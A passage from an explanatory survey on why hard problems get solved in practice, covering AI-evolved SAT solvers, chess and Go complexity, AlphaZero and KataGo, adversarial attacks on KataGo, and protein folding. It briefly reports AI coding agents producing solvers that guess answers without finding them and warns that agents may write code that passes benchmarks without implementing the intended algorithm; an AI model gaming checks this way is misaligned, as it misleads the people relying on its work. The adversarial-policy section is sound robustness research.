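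Yu and colleagues then tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition formulas, which had not been used to evolve them. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400. In the same runs, the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334, and the runner-up, Kissat, solved 331.

These numbers are comparable because they come from the same runs. In the official results of Codel and colleagues, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 formulas and Kissat solved 321. Different hardware therefore added seven and ten solved formulas, respectively, each more than half of SATLUTION's lead of 13 over the winner.

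People still designed much of the process, including the initial rules, the verifier and the program that measured performance. In an early trial without the rules, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some changes made the solver guess that a formula had a solution without finding one. Yu and colleagues also withheld the competition's scoring formula for the first 33 cycles so that the agents wouldn't optimise for it too narrowly. The agents did add their own rules, for example to avoid repeating a past mistake.

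The evolved solvers mostly refined and combined known ideas. They used bandit algorithms to choose among more heuristics, adopted symmetry breaking from one of the five original solvers, and stored clauses more compactly. The changes spanned more than 10,000 lines and were too interdependent for Yu and colleagues to measure each one's contribution.

Language models wrote part of AE-Kissat-MAB, one of the 2025 winners that have been described as human-designed. Ding, Luo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 to improve Kissat (*A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers*, 2025). For the winning version, the models mainly rewrote the function that runs its bandit. In the official results, this solver solved ten more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up but four fewer unsatisfiable ones.

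The runner-up is therefore a better human benchmark, and SATLUTION solved 16 more formulas than it did. However, Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) report in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that they entered essentially the same Kissat as in 2024 because they had spent their time on CaDiCaL instead. SATLUTION's lead was therefore over essentially the best human-written solver of 2024.

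### One solver for each family of formulas

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI agent write solvers that each need to work on only one family of formulas. They used 189 families from more than 20 years of competitions. For each family, the agent received 80% of the formulas, two hours of working time and up to ten test runs. A full attempt cost \$37 on average.

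Green and colleagues tested the solvers on the remaining formulas with a limit of 600 seconds each. For each family, they compared the specialised solver with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on that family's training formulas. The specialised solver did better in 121 of the 189 families. Its average score, which combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, was 12 times better, or five times better when the time needed to check the answers is included.

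Many of these solvers recover the original problem from the formula. In one family, each formula encodes the problem of placing more rooks on a chessboard than its rows can hold. The specialised solver detects the chessboard structure and proves by counting that the placement is impossible. Plain CDCL is bad at this kind of counting argument. About 61% of the solvers that the agent wrote construct a solution or proof directly from such structure, and 97% first check that the formula has the expected form.

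The hardness of SAT never ruled out such specialised solvers, but they were rarely worth the effort of writing. Green and colleagues estimate that for most families of formulas, having the agent write one now saves time overall if there are more than about 2,000 to solve.

Specialised solvers can fail when an input differs slightly from the training examples. In one family of graph-colouring formulas, the specialised solver scored about 10,000 times worse than its rival because a single test formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any formula the agent had seen. Without that formula, it scored 14 times better than its rival. In another family, a solver was 917 times better, but more than three times worse once Green and colleagues included the time to check its proofs.

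The competing solvers were also general-purpose, and nobody had tuned them for each problem family. Tuning them might remove some of the average fivefold advantage, since tuning alone improved Kissat's score by a factor of 4.6 on the permutation puzzles in the AutoModSAT study.

Tests in working software gave more modest results. Green and colleagues tried specialised solvers in five systems, and the solvers outperformed the built-in methods in two, both of which compare circuits. Of the other three, two are program-verification tools that reuse a solver's work from one question to the next, which the specialised solvers can't yet do. The third, the package manager Conda, can use its own higher-level solver, which is faster than translating the problem into SAT.

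Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred early specialised solvers into a general one, which they report won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition. The competition gives separate awards to AI-written solvers, so the official winner, Kissat with Satsuma, wasn't necessarily the best solver entered.

### Tuning and inherited code

Tuning can also determine which solver performs best. For *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*, Janota and Jakubův (2026) supervised AI agents that wrote primo, a solver for formulas that combine logic with linear inequalities over real numbers. They compared it with OpenSMT and Yices, the top two solvers for such formulas at the field's 2026 competition.

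| Solver | Solved of 1,753 library formulas, 30 seconds each | Solved of 519 competition formulas, 1,200 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| primo, tuned | 1,599 | 504 |
| OpenSMT, default settings | 1,578 | 502 |
| Yices, default settings | 1,563 | 495 |
| primo, default settings | 1,536 | 499 |

With default settings, primo solved fewer formulas than OpenSMT on both sets. Janota and Jakubův then searched for better settings, allowing 12 hours for each search, but didn't tune OpenSMT or Yices. The tuned version solved the most formulas, though it led by only two on the competition set. It kept that lead on the 325 formulas not used in tuning, so it hadn't simply adapted to the training formulas. It was also faster, with a score 13% better than OpenSMT's across the whole competition set. At the shorter time limit, 62 of the 77 additional formulas it solved after tuning came from a single family.

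The agents wrote primo in about a month, but it calls CaDiCaL, a human-written solver, for the logical part of the search. SATLUTION and AE-Kissat-MAB also started from existing solvers. In 2026 the SAT Competition gave Armin Biere, who leads development of Kissat and CaDiCaL, an award for open-source code that many winners had built on, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026).

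Janota and Jakubův told their agents not to read the source code of similar solvers, and plagiarism software found no substantial overlap. They couldn't rule out that the language models had learned from such code during training.

An agent can also write a fast solver that is sometimes wrong. Random testing during primo's development missed some bugs, and the team had to write more tests by hand. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) used an agent to build an earlier solver that handled nearly as many formulas as two established ones in one area of logic. The agent needed considerable human help to make the solver produce proofs that the checker Lean would accept, and some proofs still failed. In *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?*, Martins (2026) warns that an agent may write code that works on the available benchmarks without implementing the intended algorithm.

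## Go and chess programs

To prove that a player can win at chess or Go, a program has to find a first move that leaves a good second move whatever the opponent replies, and so on until the game ends. In theory, this makes such games harder than satisfiability or routing, which involve no opponent. Programs nevertheless overtook the best human players at chess in the late 1990s and at Go in the late 2010s.

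### The theorems about n × n boards

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide who can force a win from a given position in chess on an $n \times n$ board. Demaine and Hearn write in *Playing Games with Algorithms* (2001) that each side in this version has one king, and the numbers of its other pieces grow with the board. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete too.

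Both theorems depend on how the rules treat repetition. In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Sometimes the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, a situation called *ko*. Robson's proof uses the basic ko rule, used in Japan, which forbids recapturing at once but permits longer cycles. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) had already proved that Go is PSPACE-hard. Ko fights take it beyond that, as John Tromp explains in a mailing-list thread started by Castelán Castro (2018), *Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson*.

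Chinese rules forbid any earlier board position from recurring, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole history of the game, which can be exponentially long. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) proved that this version of Go is complete for exponential space, a class that contains all of EXPTIME, if the input includes a compact description of the positions already played. Without that description, the question Robson asked in the 1980s is still open. James Storer proved that $n \times n$ chess is only PSPACE-complete if the game is drawn after a polynomial number of moves without progress, much like the fifty-move rule in ordinary chess.

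Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof translates a game about formulas into chess. In the formula game, each player changes one of their own true-or-false variables per turn, and loses if their own formula is true after their move. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (Zhang, 2022) describes how a chess position can imitate this. Each variable becomes a cluster of pieces in which its owner moves a rook to switch the value. When Black's losing formula becomes true, White's queens can leave these clusters through exits that match the current values. They then pass through other clusters, which represent the formula's clauses, and checkmate a king trapped by pieces that can't move. White can therefore force a win exactly when the first player can win the formula game. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein admitted that "players would have a hard time trying to reach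 our board positions". Bläser and Czerner's Go positions can arise through legal play, but no sensible player would aim for them either.

The theorems concern growth with $n$, so they imply nothing directly about chess on 8 × 8 squares or Go on 19 × 19 points. Go on the standard board has roughly $10^{172}$ positions, but a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a game hard. Fraenkel later illustrated this with nim, in which players take tokens from heaps and whoever takes the last one wins. Even moderately large games of nim have more possible moves than chess, yet the winning strategy is simple. If the heap sizes are written in binary and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in every column, so the player to move loses. Fraenkel asked whether chess might also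 have an easy strategy that nobody has found. Robert Hearn, who tried to prove that Go under the no-repetition rule needs exponential space, wrote on a mailing list that he didn't think such results were really relevant to computer Go.

### How AlphaZero and KataGo choose a move

In 2016 the leading chess program, Stockfish, evaluated positions using hand-designed features, such as king safety, and searched tens of millions of positions per second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which replaced these features with a neural network that has two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, works in much the same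 way.

The network's first impression isn't reliable enough on its own, so the program uses it to guide a search. The search builds a tree of positions through repeated *playouts*, also called visits. Each playout starts at the current position and repeatedly moves to the child position $c$ with the highest score:

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}.$$

This is the version in Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N(c)$ is the number of playouts through $c$ so far, and the sum counts the playouts through all the alternatives. The second term favours moves with a high policy probability and relatively few playouts. It has the same purpose as the bonus for rarely tried rules in the SAT solver Kissat_MAB.

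Suppose the search has made 100 playouts from a position with three legal moves:

| Move | Policy $P$ | Playouts $N$ | Average value $V$ | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 69 | 0.20 | 0.094 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.30 | 21 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.100 | 0.320 |

The next playout goes to C. The policy gave this move a low probability, but its ten playouts have gone slightly better on average than A's. Below C, the program applies the same formula from the point of view of whichever player is to move, until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position. If the value is −0.33, because the opponent has a strong reply, C's average drops to 0.17 and its score to 0.26. The following playout therefore goes to A. After the last playout, the program normally plays the move that received the most playouts.

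This makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### Training by self-play

AlphaZero started with random network weights and learned from games against itself, choosing every move by search. For each position in these games, it recorded the share of playouts $\pi_a$ that the search gave to each move $a$, and the final result $z$. It then adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

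$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ and $p_a$ are the network's value and policy outputs and $k$ is a small constant. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so copying the search improves the policy, and a better policy makes the next search stronger.

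AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72.

KataGo needed far less computing than AlphaZero or ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 processor-years and ELF took about 74, while KataGo passed ELF after 1.4, though AlphaZero used a different type of processor. One of Wu's improvements gives the network more to learn from each finished game. The result alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end, so a mistake in one corner produces a correction for that corner.

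Both programs add random noise to the policy during training so that the search tries unusual moves. Even so, nearly all their training positions come from games in which both players favor and overlook the same moves.

### How much stronger than people?

Players compare strength with the Elo scale, on which a rating lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

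per game, counting a draw as half. AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish correspond to a lead of about 100.

The lead over people is harder to measure because the programs win too often. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A player with a lead of 315 Elo points wins 86% of games and has about a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row. This is good evidence that ELF's lead was more than about 300 points, but it doesn't show whether it was 400 or 1,000. KataGo later beat ELF and has since trained for much longer. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits per move.

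Chess engine rating lists put the best engines several hundred points above any human. These ratings come from games between engines, so comparing them with human ratings gives only a rough idea of the gap.

### How far from perfect play?

A program can be much stronger than people without being close to perfect. *Solving* a game means proving the result when both sides play perfectly. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did this for checkers in 2007 and found that the starting position is a draw. Hiroki Takizawa reported in 2023 that Othello is also a draw. On $n \times n$ boards, checkers is EXPTIME-complete without a rule that limits the length of the game, and Othello is PSPACE-complete, but neither theorem prevented a solution on the standard 8 × 8 board.

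Chess has been solved only for positions with few pieces, through *endgame tablebases*. To build one, a program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks as lost those in which the player to move has been checkmated. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to one lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, but a game starts with 32. *Solving chess* describes progress towards a full solution as "extremely limited".

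Go is further from a solution. In the thread that Castelán Castro started, Junyan Xu wrote that players had settled on a four-point win for Black on a 6 × 6 board, but that nobody had proved it by computer. The standard board has 361 intersections, compared with 36 on the smaller one.

Nobody knows how far the best engines are from perfect play on full-size boards. Many experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, an engine that never loses gets at least the result that perfect play guarantees, even if it sometimes misses a chance to win. Go normally has no draws because the second player receives a fractional bonus, typically 7.5 points, so one side must have a winning strategy from the empty board.

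Game theorists measure how far a program is from perfect play by its *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against a perfect player. They can't calculate this for Go, but any opponent that regularly beats a program gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent. Their attacker was a smaller network that learned much as KataGo does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could run KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

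The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left doomed stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, those stones cancelled the territory around them, and the attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. When Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost the next 1,000 games.

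Researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo and produced a more serious attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

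This *cyclic* attack won 97% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which was using 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it plays so badly in general that amateurs beat it.

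People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have used the attack to beat several other leading programs. The trained attacker, which predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

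### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. But after further training against the updated network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later KataGo networks, along with two other defences of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. Convolutional layers combine information from small patches of the board, so they might process each part of a ring separately and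 fail to detect that it closes. A transformer can connect distant points directly.

New attackers beat all three defences:

| Defended network | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
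| Defender after nine rounds | cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Defender after nine rounds | cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the *gift* attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This saves a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

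The nine rounds of training gave partial protection. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Even the final attacker won only 59% at 4,096 visits, well below the 97% of games that the undefended network had lost. But the training also made the defender weaker in ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from.

The transformer had much less training than the other defenders, which is why its attacker's share is so large. Tseng and colleagues estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans, so its weakness isn't simply poor play. At 512 visits it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation.

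*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests ResTNet, a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, against the cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet is more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudges some cyclic positions.

### Hard positions or gaps in training?

One possible explanation for these attacks is that KataGo plays well on average but still fails in the worst case. Wang and colleagues write that it "must have weak spots" because optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. On this view, ordinary games rarely reach the positions that are hard to evaluate, but an attacker searches for them. Self-play would already have exposed the easy exploits, which would explain why the remaining ones took thousands of processor-days to find.

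But the positions in these attacks aren't hard. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur who takes over from KataGo at the right moment can defend correctly almost every time. Against the cyclic attack, the defender only has to capture the small group inside the ring, which has few empty points around it and no way to escape. Against the gift attack, the defender only has to keep the two stones. An amateur couldn't do this if the positions required exponential search. The EXPTIME theorem can't explain the failures either, because they happen on the standard board.

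A failure of training fits the evidence better. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method doesn't work for large rings. The same network guides the search, so its mistakes direct the extra visits to the wrong places, and even ten million visits don't reliably find a defence that a person sees quickly. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that neither copy uses. All the open-source programs known to be vulnerable trained this way, although nobody has shown that a different method would produce a strong program without the weakness.

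Pigeonhole formulas are similarly easy for people but hard for solvers limited to resolution. Haken's theorem shows that these solvers need exponentially many steps on them, whatever heuristics they use. No such theorem exists for networks trained by self-play, so better training might be enough to fix their mistakes on positions that people find easy.

Tseng and colleagues think that a program could become fully robust by training against a large enough collection of attacks, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Most of the computing goes into finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much as training the defender in their nine rounds.

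## How real proteins fold quickly

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds. Their order is the protein's *sequence*, which genes encode. Most natural chains fold into a compact shape, the *native structure*, which determines what the protein does. In the early 1960s, Christian Anfinsen and Edgar Haber showed that the purified enzyme ribonuclease folds by itself in salty water. Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, take this as proof that the sequence alone contains the information that determines the structure.

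Biochemists usually assume that a protein's native structure is the shape with the lowest *free energy*, a quantity that combines energy and disorder. Finding this shape is NP-hard in several mathematical models, yet many real proteins fold within seconds. Natural selection favors proteins that fold well, because an organism whose proteins fold badly is less likely to survive. By contrast, researchers trained the attackers of the Go program KataGo to seek out positions that it misjudges.

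### A four-bead protein

In 1985 Ken Dill proposed the *hydrophobic-polar* (HP) model, which replaces the twenty amino acids with two kinds of bead. H beads repel water and P beads attract it. Each bead has its own point on a grid, and neighbours in the chain sit on adjacent points. Two H beads form a *contact* if they are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. Each contact lowers the energy by 1, so the lowest-energy shapes gather the H beads in the middle, much as real proteins bury their water-repelling parts.

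The chain HPPH can take 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 shapes on a square grid. Its first step can go in four directions, and each of the next two can go in three, since the chain can't turn straight back. None of the shapes crosses itself, because a path needs at least four steps to return to its start. The two H beads touch only if the chain turns twice in the same direction to make a U. There are four choices for the first step and two for the direction of the turns, so eight shapes have energy −1 and the other 28 have energy 0. The eight are rotations and mirror images of one another, so HPPH has a single best fold.

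In *Prototeins* (American Scientist, 1998), Brian Hayes describes trying every fold of every sequence up to 14 beads long. He reports that each extra bead multiplies the number of shapes by about 2.6. Only 955 of the 16,384 possible 14-bead sequences have a single best fold. Aichholzer, Bremner and colleagues proved in *Long Proteins with Unique Optimal Foldings in the H-P Model* that such sequences exist at every even length if the chain's ends join to form a loop.

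### The hardness proofs and their models

*Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* (Ngo and Marks, 1991) gave the first hardness proof, for chains of carbon atoms in three dimensions. It starts from PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. For the list 1, 3, 2, the chain has three straight stretches with lengths in those proportions, connected by joints that can rotate. The ends are so far apart that every stretch must lean in one of two directions, and the total length leaning each way must be the same. The chain can span this distance at its lowest possible energy only if the numbers split evenly, here as 3 = 1 + 2.

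This construction depends on being free to choose which joints rotate and which are stiff, and to switch off nearly all forces between distant parts of the chain. Ngo and Marks noted that a fast method for proteins could still exist if it used "protein-specific properties that prohibit the simple geometric constructions" in their proof. They named compactness as one candidate, since real proteins have hardly any empty space inside.

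The proof also measures an instance by its number of rotating joints, not by the length of the chain. Istrail and Lam (2009), in *Combinatorial Algorithms for Protein Folding in Lattice Models*, consider this a shortcoming because the chain can be exponentially longer than the list of numbers it encodes. PARTITION is hard only when the numbers are huge, because a program can solve it for small numbers by keeping a table of all the sums it can reach. A list of 100 numbers with 30 digits each would need a chain of more than $10^{31}$ atoms.

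In the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, Unger and Moult (1993) gave a hardness proof for amino acids on a three-dimensional grid where each point has 26 neighbours. The energy of each pair depends on the two kinds of amino acid and the distance between them, and the proof relies on being able to set these energies freely. In the same year Aviezri Fraenkel, co-author of the theorem on $n \times n$ chess, published a hardness proof for a model in which the protein is a network of amino acids rather than a chain. The energies have to be chosen so that the best arrangement looks like a chain.

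Later proofs limited the number of amino-acid types. Ashwin Nayak, Alistair Sinclair and Uri Zwick used a fixed number, about $10^{300}$, and John Atkins and William Hart reduced it to 12. In 1998 two teams reduced it to two, the number in Dill's HP model. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that the HP model is NP-hard on a cubic grid, where even deciding whether the H beads can fill a perfect cube is NP-complete. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard on a square grid in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*.

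Crescenzi and colleagues translated the problem of finding a path that visits every node of a network exactly once into a folding problem. Each node becomes a bundle of identical strings of beads that encode the node. The best fold lays all the strings side by side, so that their middle sections form a large square of H beads. Codes for linked nodes differ in fewer places than codes for unlinked ones, and every difference between neighbouring strings reduces the number of contacts. The strings can therefore reach the target score only if the bundles lie in the order of such a path. A more complex version connects all the strings into one chain.

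For a network of ten nodes, small enough to solve by hand, the strings contain about $4 \times 10^{81}$ beads in total, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The total grows in proportion to $n^{70}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. This is polynomial, as a reduction requires. Crescenzi and colleagues chose these lengths to make the proof work, and much shorter chains could also be hard, but the theorem doesn't show that any chain of a few hundred beads is.

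A more realistic model could be easier or harder to solve. In *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?*, Bahi, Bienia and colleagues (2013) point out that the square-grid proof allows shapes that a straight chain could never fold into without passing through itself. They didn't prove that excluding these shapes makes the problem easy. Istrail and Lam warn against assuming that extra detail always makes a model harder to solve. By 2009, a fast algorithm could guarantee 86% of the maximum number of contacts in a model that adds side branches to the chain. No one had proved as good a guarantee for plain chains.

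### Levinthal's calculation

The biologist Cyrus Levinthal had already raised the question of folding speed in the late 1960s, before NP-completeness existed as a concept. A common version of his argument appears in Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*. Suppose a protein has 101 amino acids, and each of the 100 bonds between them can take three positions. The chain then has

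$$3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}$$

shapes. If it tried $10^{13}$ of them per second, or $3 \times 10^{20}$ per year, it would need more than $10^{27}$ years to go through them all.

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, estimated that a protein that folds in a few seconds has time to try at most about $10^8$ shapes, and concluded that it doesn't search at random. He suggested that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest.

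Having many possible shapes doesn't by itself make folding hard, just as having many possible moves doesn't make nim hard. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, notes that if each amino acid could settle into its native position independently of the others, there would be just as many shapes, but folding would not be NP-hard.

### How a small bias shortens the search

Zwanzig and colleagues calculated how long folding would take in that independent case. Each of the $N$ bonds is either correct or in one of $\nu$ wrong positions, and a wrong position costs an energy $U$. Wrong bonds become correct at a rate $k_1$, and correct bonds become wrong at a rate $k_0$. The laws of thermodynamics fix the ratio of these rates:

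$$K = \frac{k_0}{k_1} = \nu e^{-U/kT},$$

where $kT$ is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Over a long time, each bond is correct with probability $1/(1+K)$, so all $N$ are correct together with probability $(1+K)^{-N}$. The fully correct chain breaks up at a rate $Nk_0$, since any of its bonds can flip. For the chain to be correct that share of the time, the average wait before it gets there must be about

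$$\tau \approx \frac{(1+K)^N}{N k_0}.$$

The table gives this formula's results for 100 bonds with two wrong positions each and $k_1 = 10^9$ per second, the values Zwanzig and colleagues used.

| Energy cost of a wrong position | Chance that a given bond is correct | Average time to fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | $8 \times 10^{28}$ years |
| $1\,kT$ | 58% | 380,000 years |
| $2\,kT$ | 79% | 1 second |
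| $3\,kT$ | 91% | about 1 microsecond |

The rate $k_1$ is a guess, but an error of a few powers of ten would only slightly change the energy needed to fold in a second. $2\,kT$ is a small energy, since thermal motion alone often supplies that much.

Zwanzig and colleagues call their model highly simplified, and it doesn't explain why folded proteins stay folded. With an energy penalty of $2\,kT$ per wrong bond, the chain reaches the correct shape after about a second but is in that shape only $4 \times 10^{-11}$ of the time. To be fully correct half the time, it would need a penalty of about $5.7\,kT$, which is still modest and would make the chain fold even faster.

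The calculation is an answer to Levinthal's argument but not to the hardness theorems, because it treats the bonds as independent, so they can't conflict. The hardness proofs depend on choices in one part of the chain restricting choices elsewhere.

### Funnels and frustration

In a real protein, bringing two amino acids together can force others apart or push unsuitable ones into contact. Physicists call this conflict *frustration*. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues illustrate it in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* with two 27-bead sequences on a cubic grid. The beads come in two kinds, and the most compact shapes have 28 contacts. A contact has energy −3 if its beads are the same kind and −1 if they are different.

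In the best fold of the first sequence, all 28 contacts join beads of the same kind, for a total energy of −84. Most shapes with slightly higher energy are very similar to it. One with energy −78, for instance, has 26 of the same contacts. The second sequence's best fold has four weak contacts, so its energy is −76. Another shape of that sequence has energy −72 but shares only nine contacts with the best fold. A chain in that shape has to undo most of its structure to reach the best fold. In simulations, only the first sequence folds well.

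The *energy landscape* of a protein is its energy as a function of its shape. Levinthal's random search would apply if this landscape were flat with a single hole, like a golf course. In a *funnel*, the energy falls on average as the shape gets closer to the native structure, so the chain can reach that structure from almost any starting shape and by many routes. Conflicting interactions add bumps and pits to the slope.

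Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes worked out how rough the landscape can be before the chain gets stuck. Suppose there are $W$ compact shapes with little resemblance to the native structure, and their energies vary randomly with standard deviation $\Delta E$. At temperature $T$, the chain spends nearly all its time among roughly

$$W e^{-\Delta E^2 / 2(kT)^2}$$

of them. With about 1.5 compact shapes per amino acid, a chain of 100 has $W = 1.5^{100} \approx 4 \times 10^{17}$. If $\Delta E$ is $5\,kT$, the chain still moves among about $10^{12}$ shapes. At $9\,kT$ the number drops to about one, and the chain is trapped in whichever low-energy shape it has found. Liquids that cool into glass get stuck in much the same way.

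A sequence folds reliably if the pull towards its native structure takes over before this trapping begins. Bryngelson and Wolynes explained this with the principle of *minimal frustration*, under which contacts in the native structure mostly support one another, while other contacts are as likely to help as to hinder.

The funnel model explains why fast folding is possible but not which forces produce the slope in a particular protein. Karplus also notes that real landscapes may not be simple funnels. The protein CI2 folds faster as the temperature rises from about 25°C, which suggests that it must cross energy barriers. At higher temperatures, further warming slows folding, as expected for a smoother funnel.

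### Did evolution select sequences that fold?

Istrail and Lam call it a fallacy to conclude that nature solves NP-hard problems quickly because proteins fold in seconds. The theorem that folding is NP-hard in the HP model covers every possible sequence of H and P beads, while a cell folds only the proteins that its genes encode. Bryngelson and colleagues see two ways to reconcile the theorems with nature, and NP-hardness alone doesn't show which is right. Natural proteins may belong to a subset of sequences that can reach their lowest energy quickly, or they may not reach it at all.

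Experiments on random sequences support the first explanation. Bryngelson and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which most random and early designed sequences had several folded structures instead of one. If natural proteins usually fold into one structure, evolution probably removed many that didn't. Some frustration could remain, though, because a protein only has to fold quickly enough and stay folded long enough to do its job.

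Sequences that fold well needn't be very rare, however. Karplus describes simulations of 200 random sequences of 27 beads on a cubic grid. At least 30 of them (15%) reached their lowest-energy shape within about $5 \times 10^7$ moves, although the chain has around $10^{16}$ shapes. The share is probably different for real proteins, which are longer and interact in more complicated ways. But there are about $10^{130}$ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, so evolution could find plenty that fold well even if only a tiny fraction do.

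Computer design, like evolution, can find sequences that fold. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues used a computer to design Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold not seen in nature. It folded as planned and was extremely stable. AI systems now design many more such proteins. Design is also a form of selection, since the program searches for a sequence whose interactions favour the intended structure.

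Evolution may still have made natural proteins fold more smoothly. Baker's laboratory reported in 2007 that Top7, a designed protein, folds in at least three phases and that some of its fragments are stable on their own. Natural proteins of similar size mostly fold in a single step. The laboratory concluded that smooth folding is a product of natural selection and not a general property of chains that fold, although it studied only one designed protein.

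### Proteins that don't reach their lowest energy

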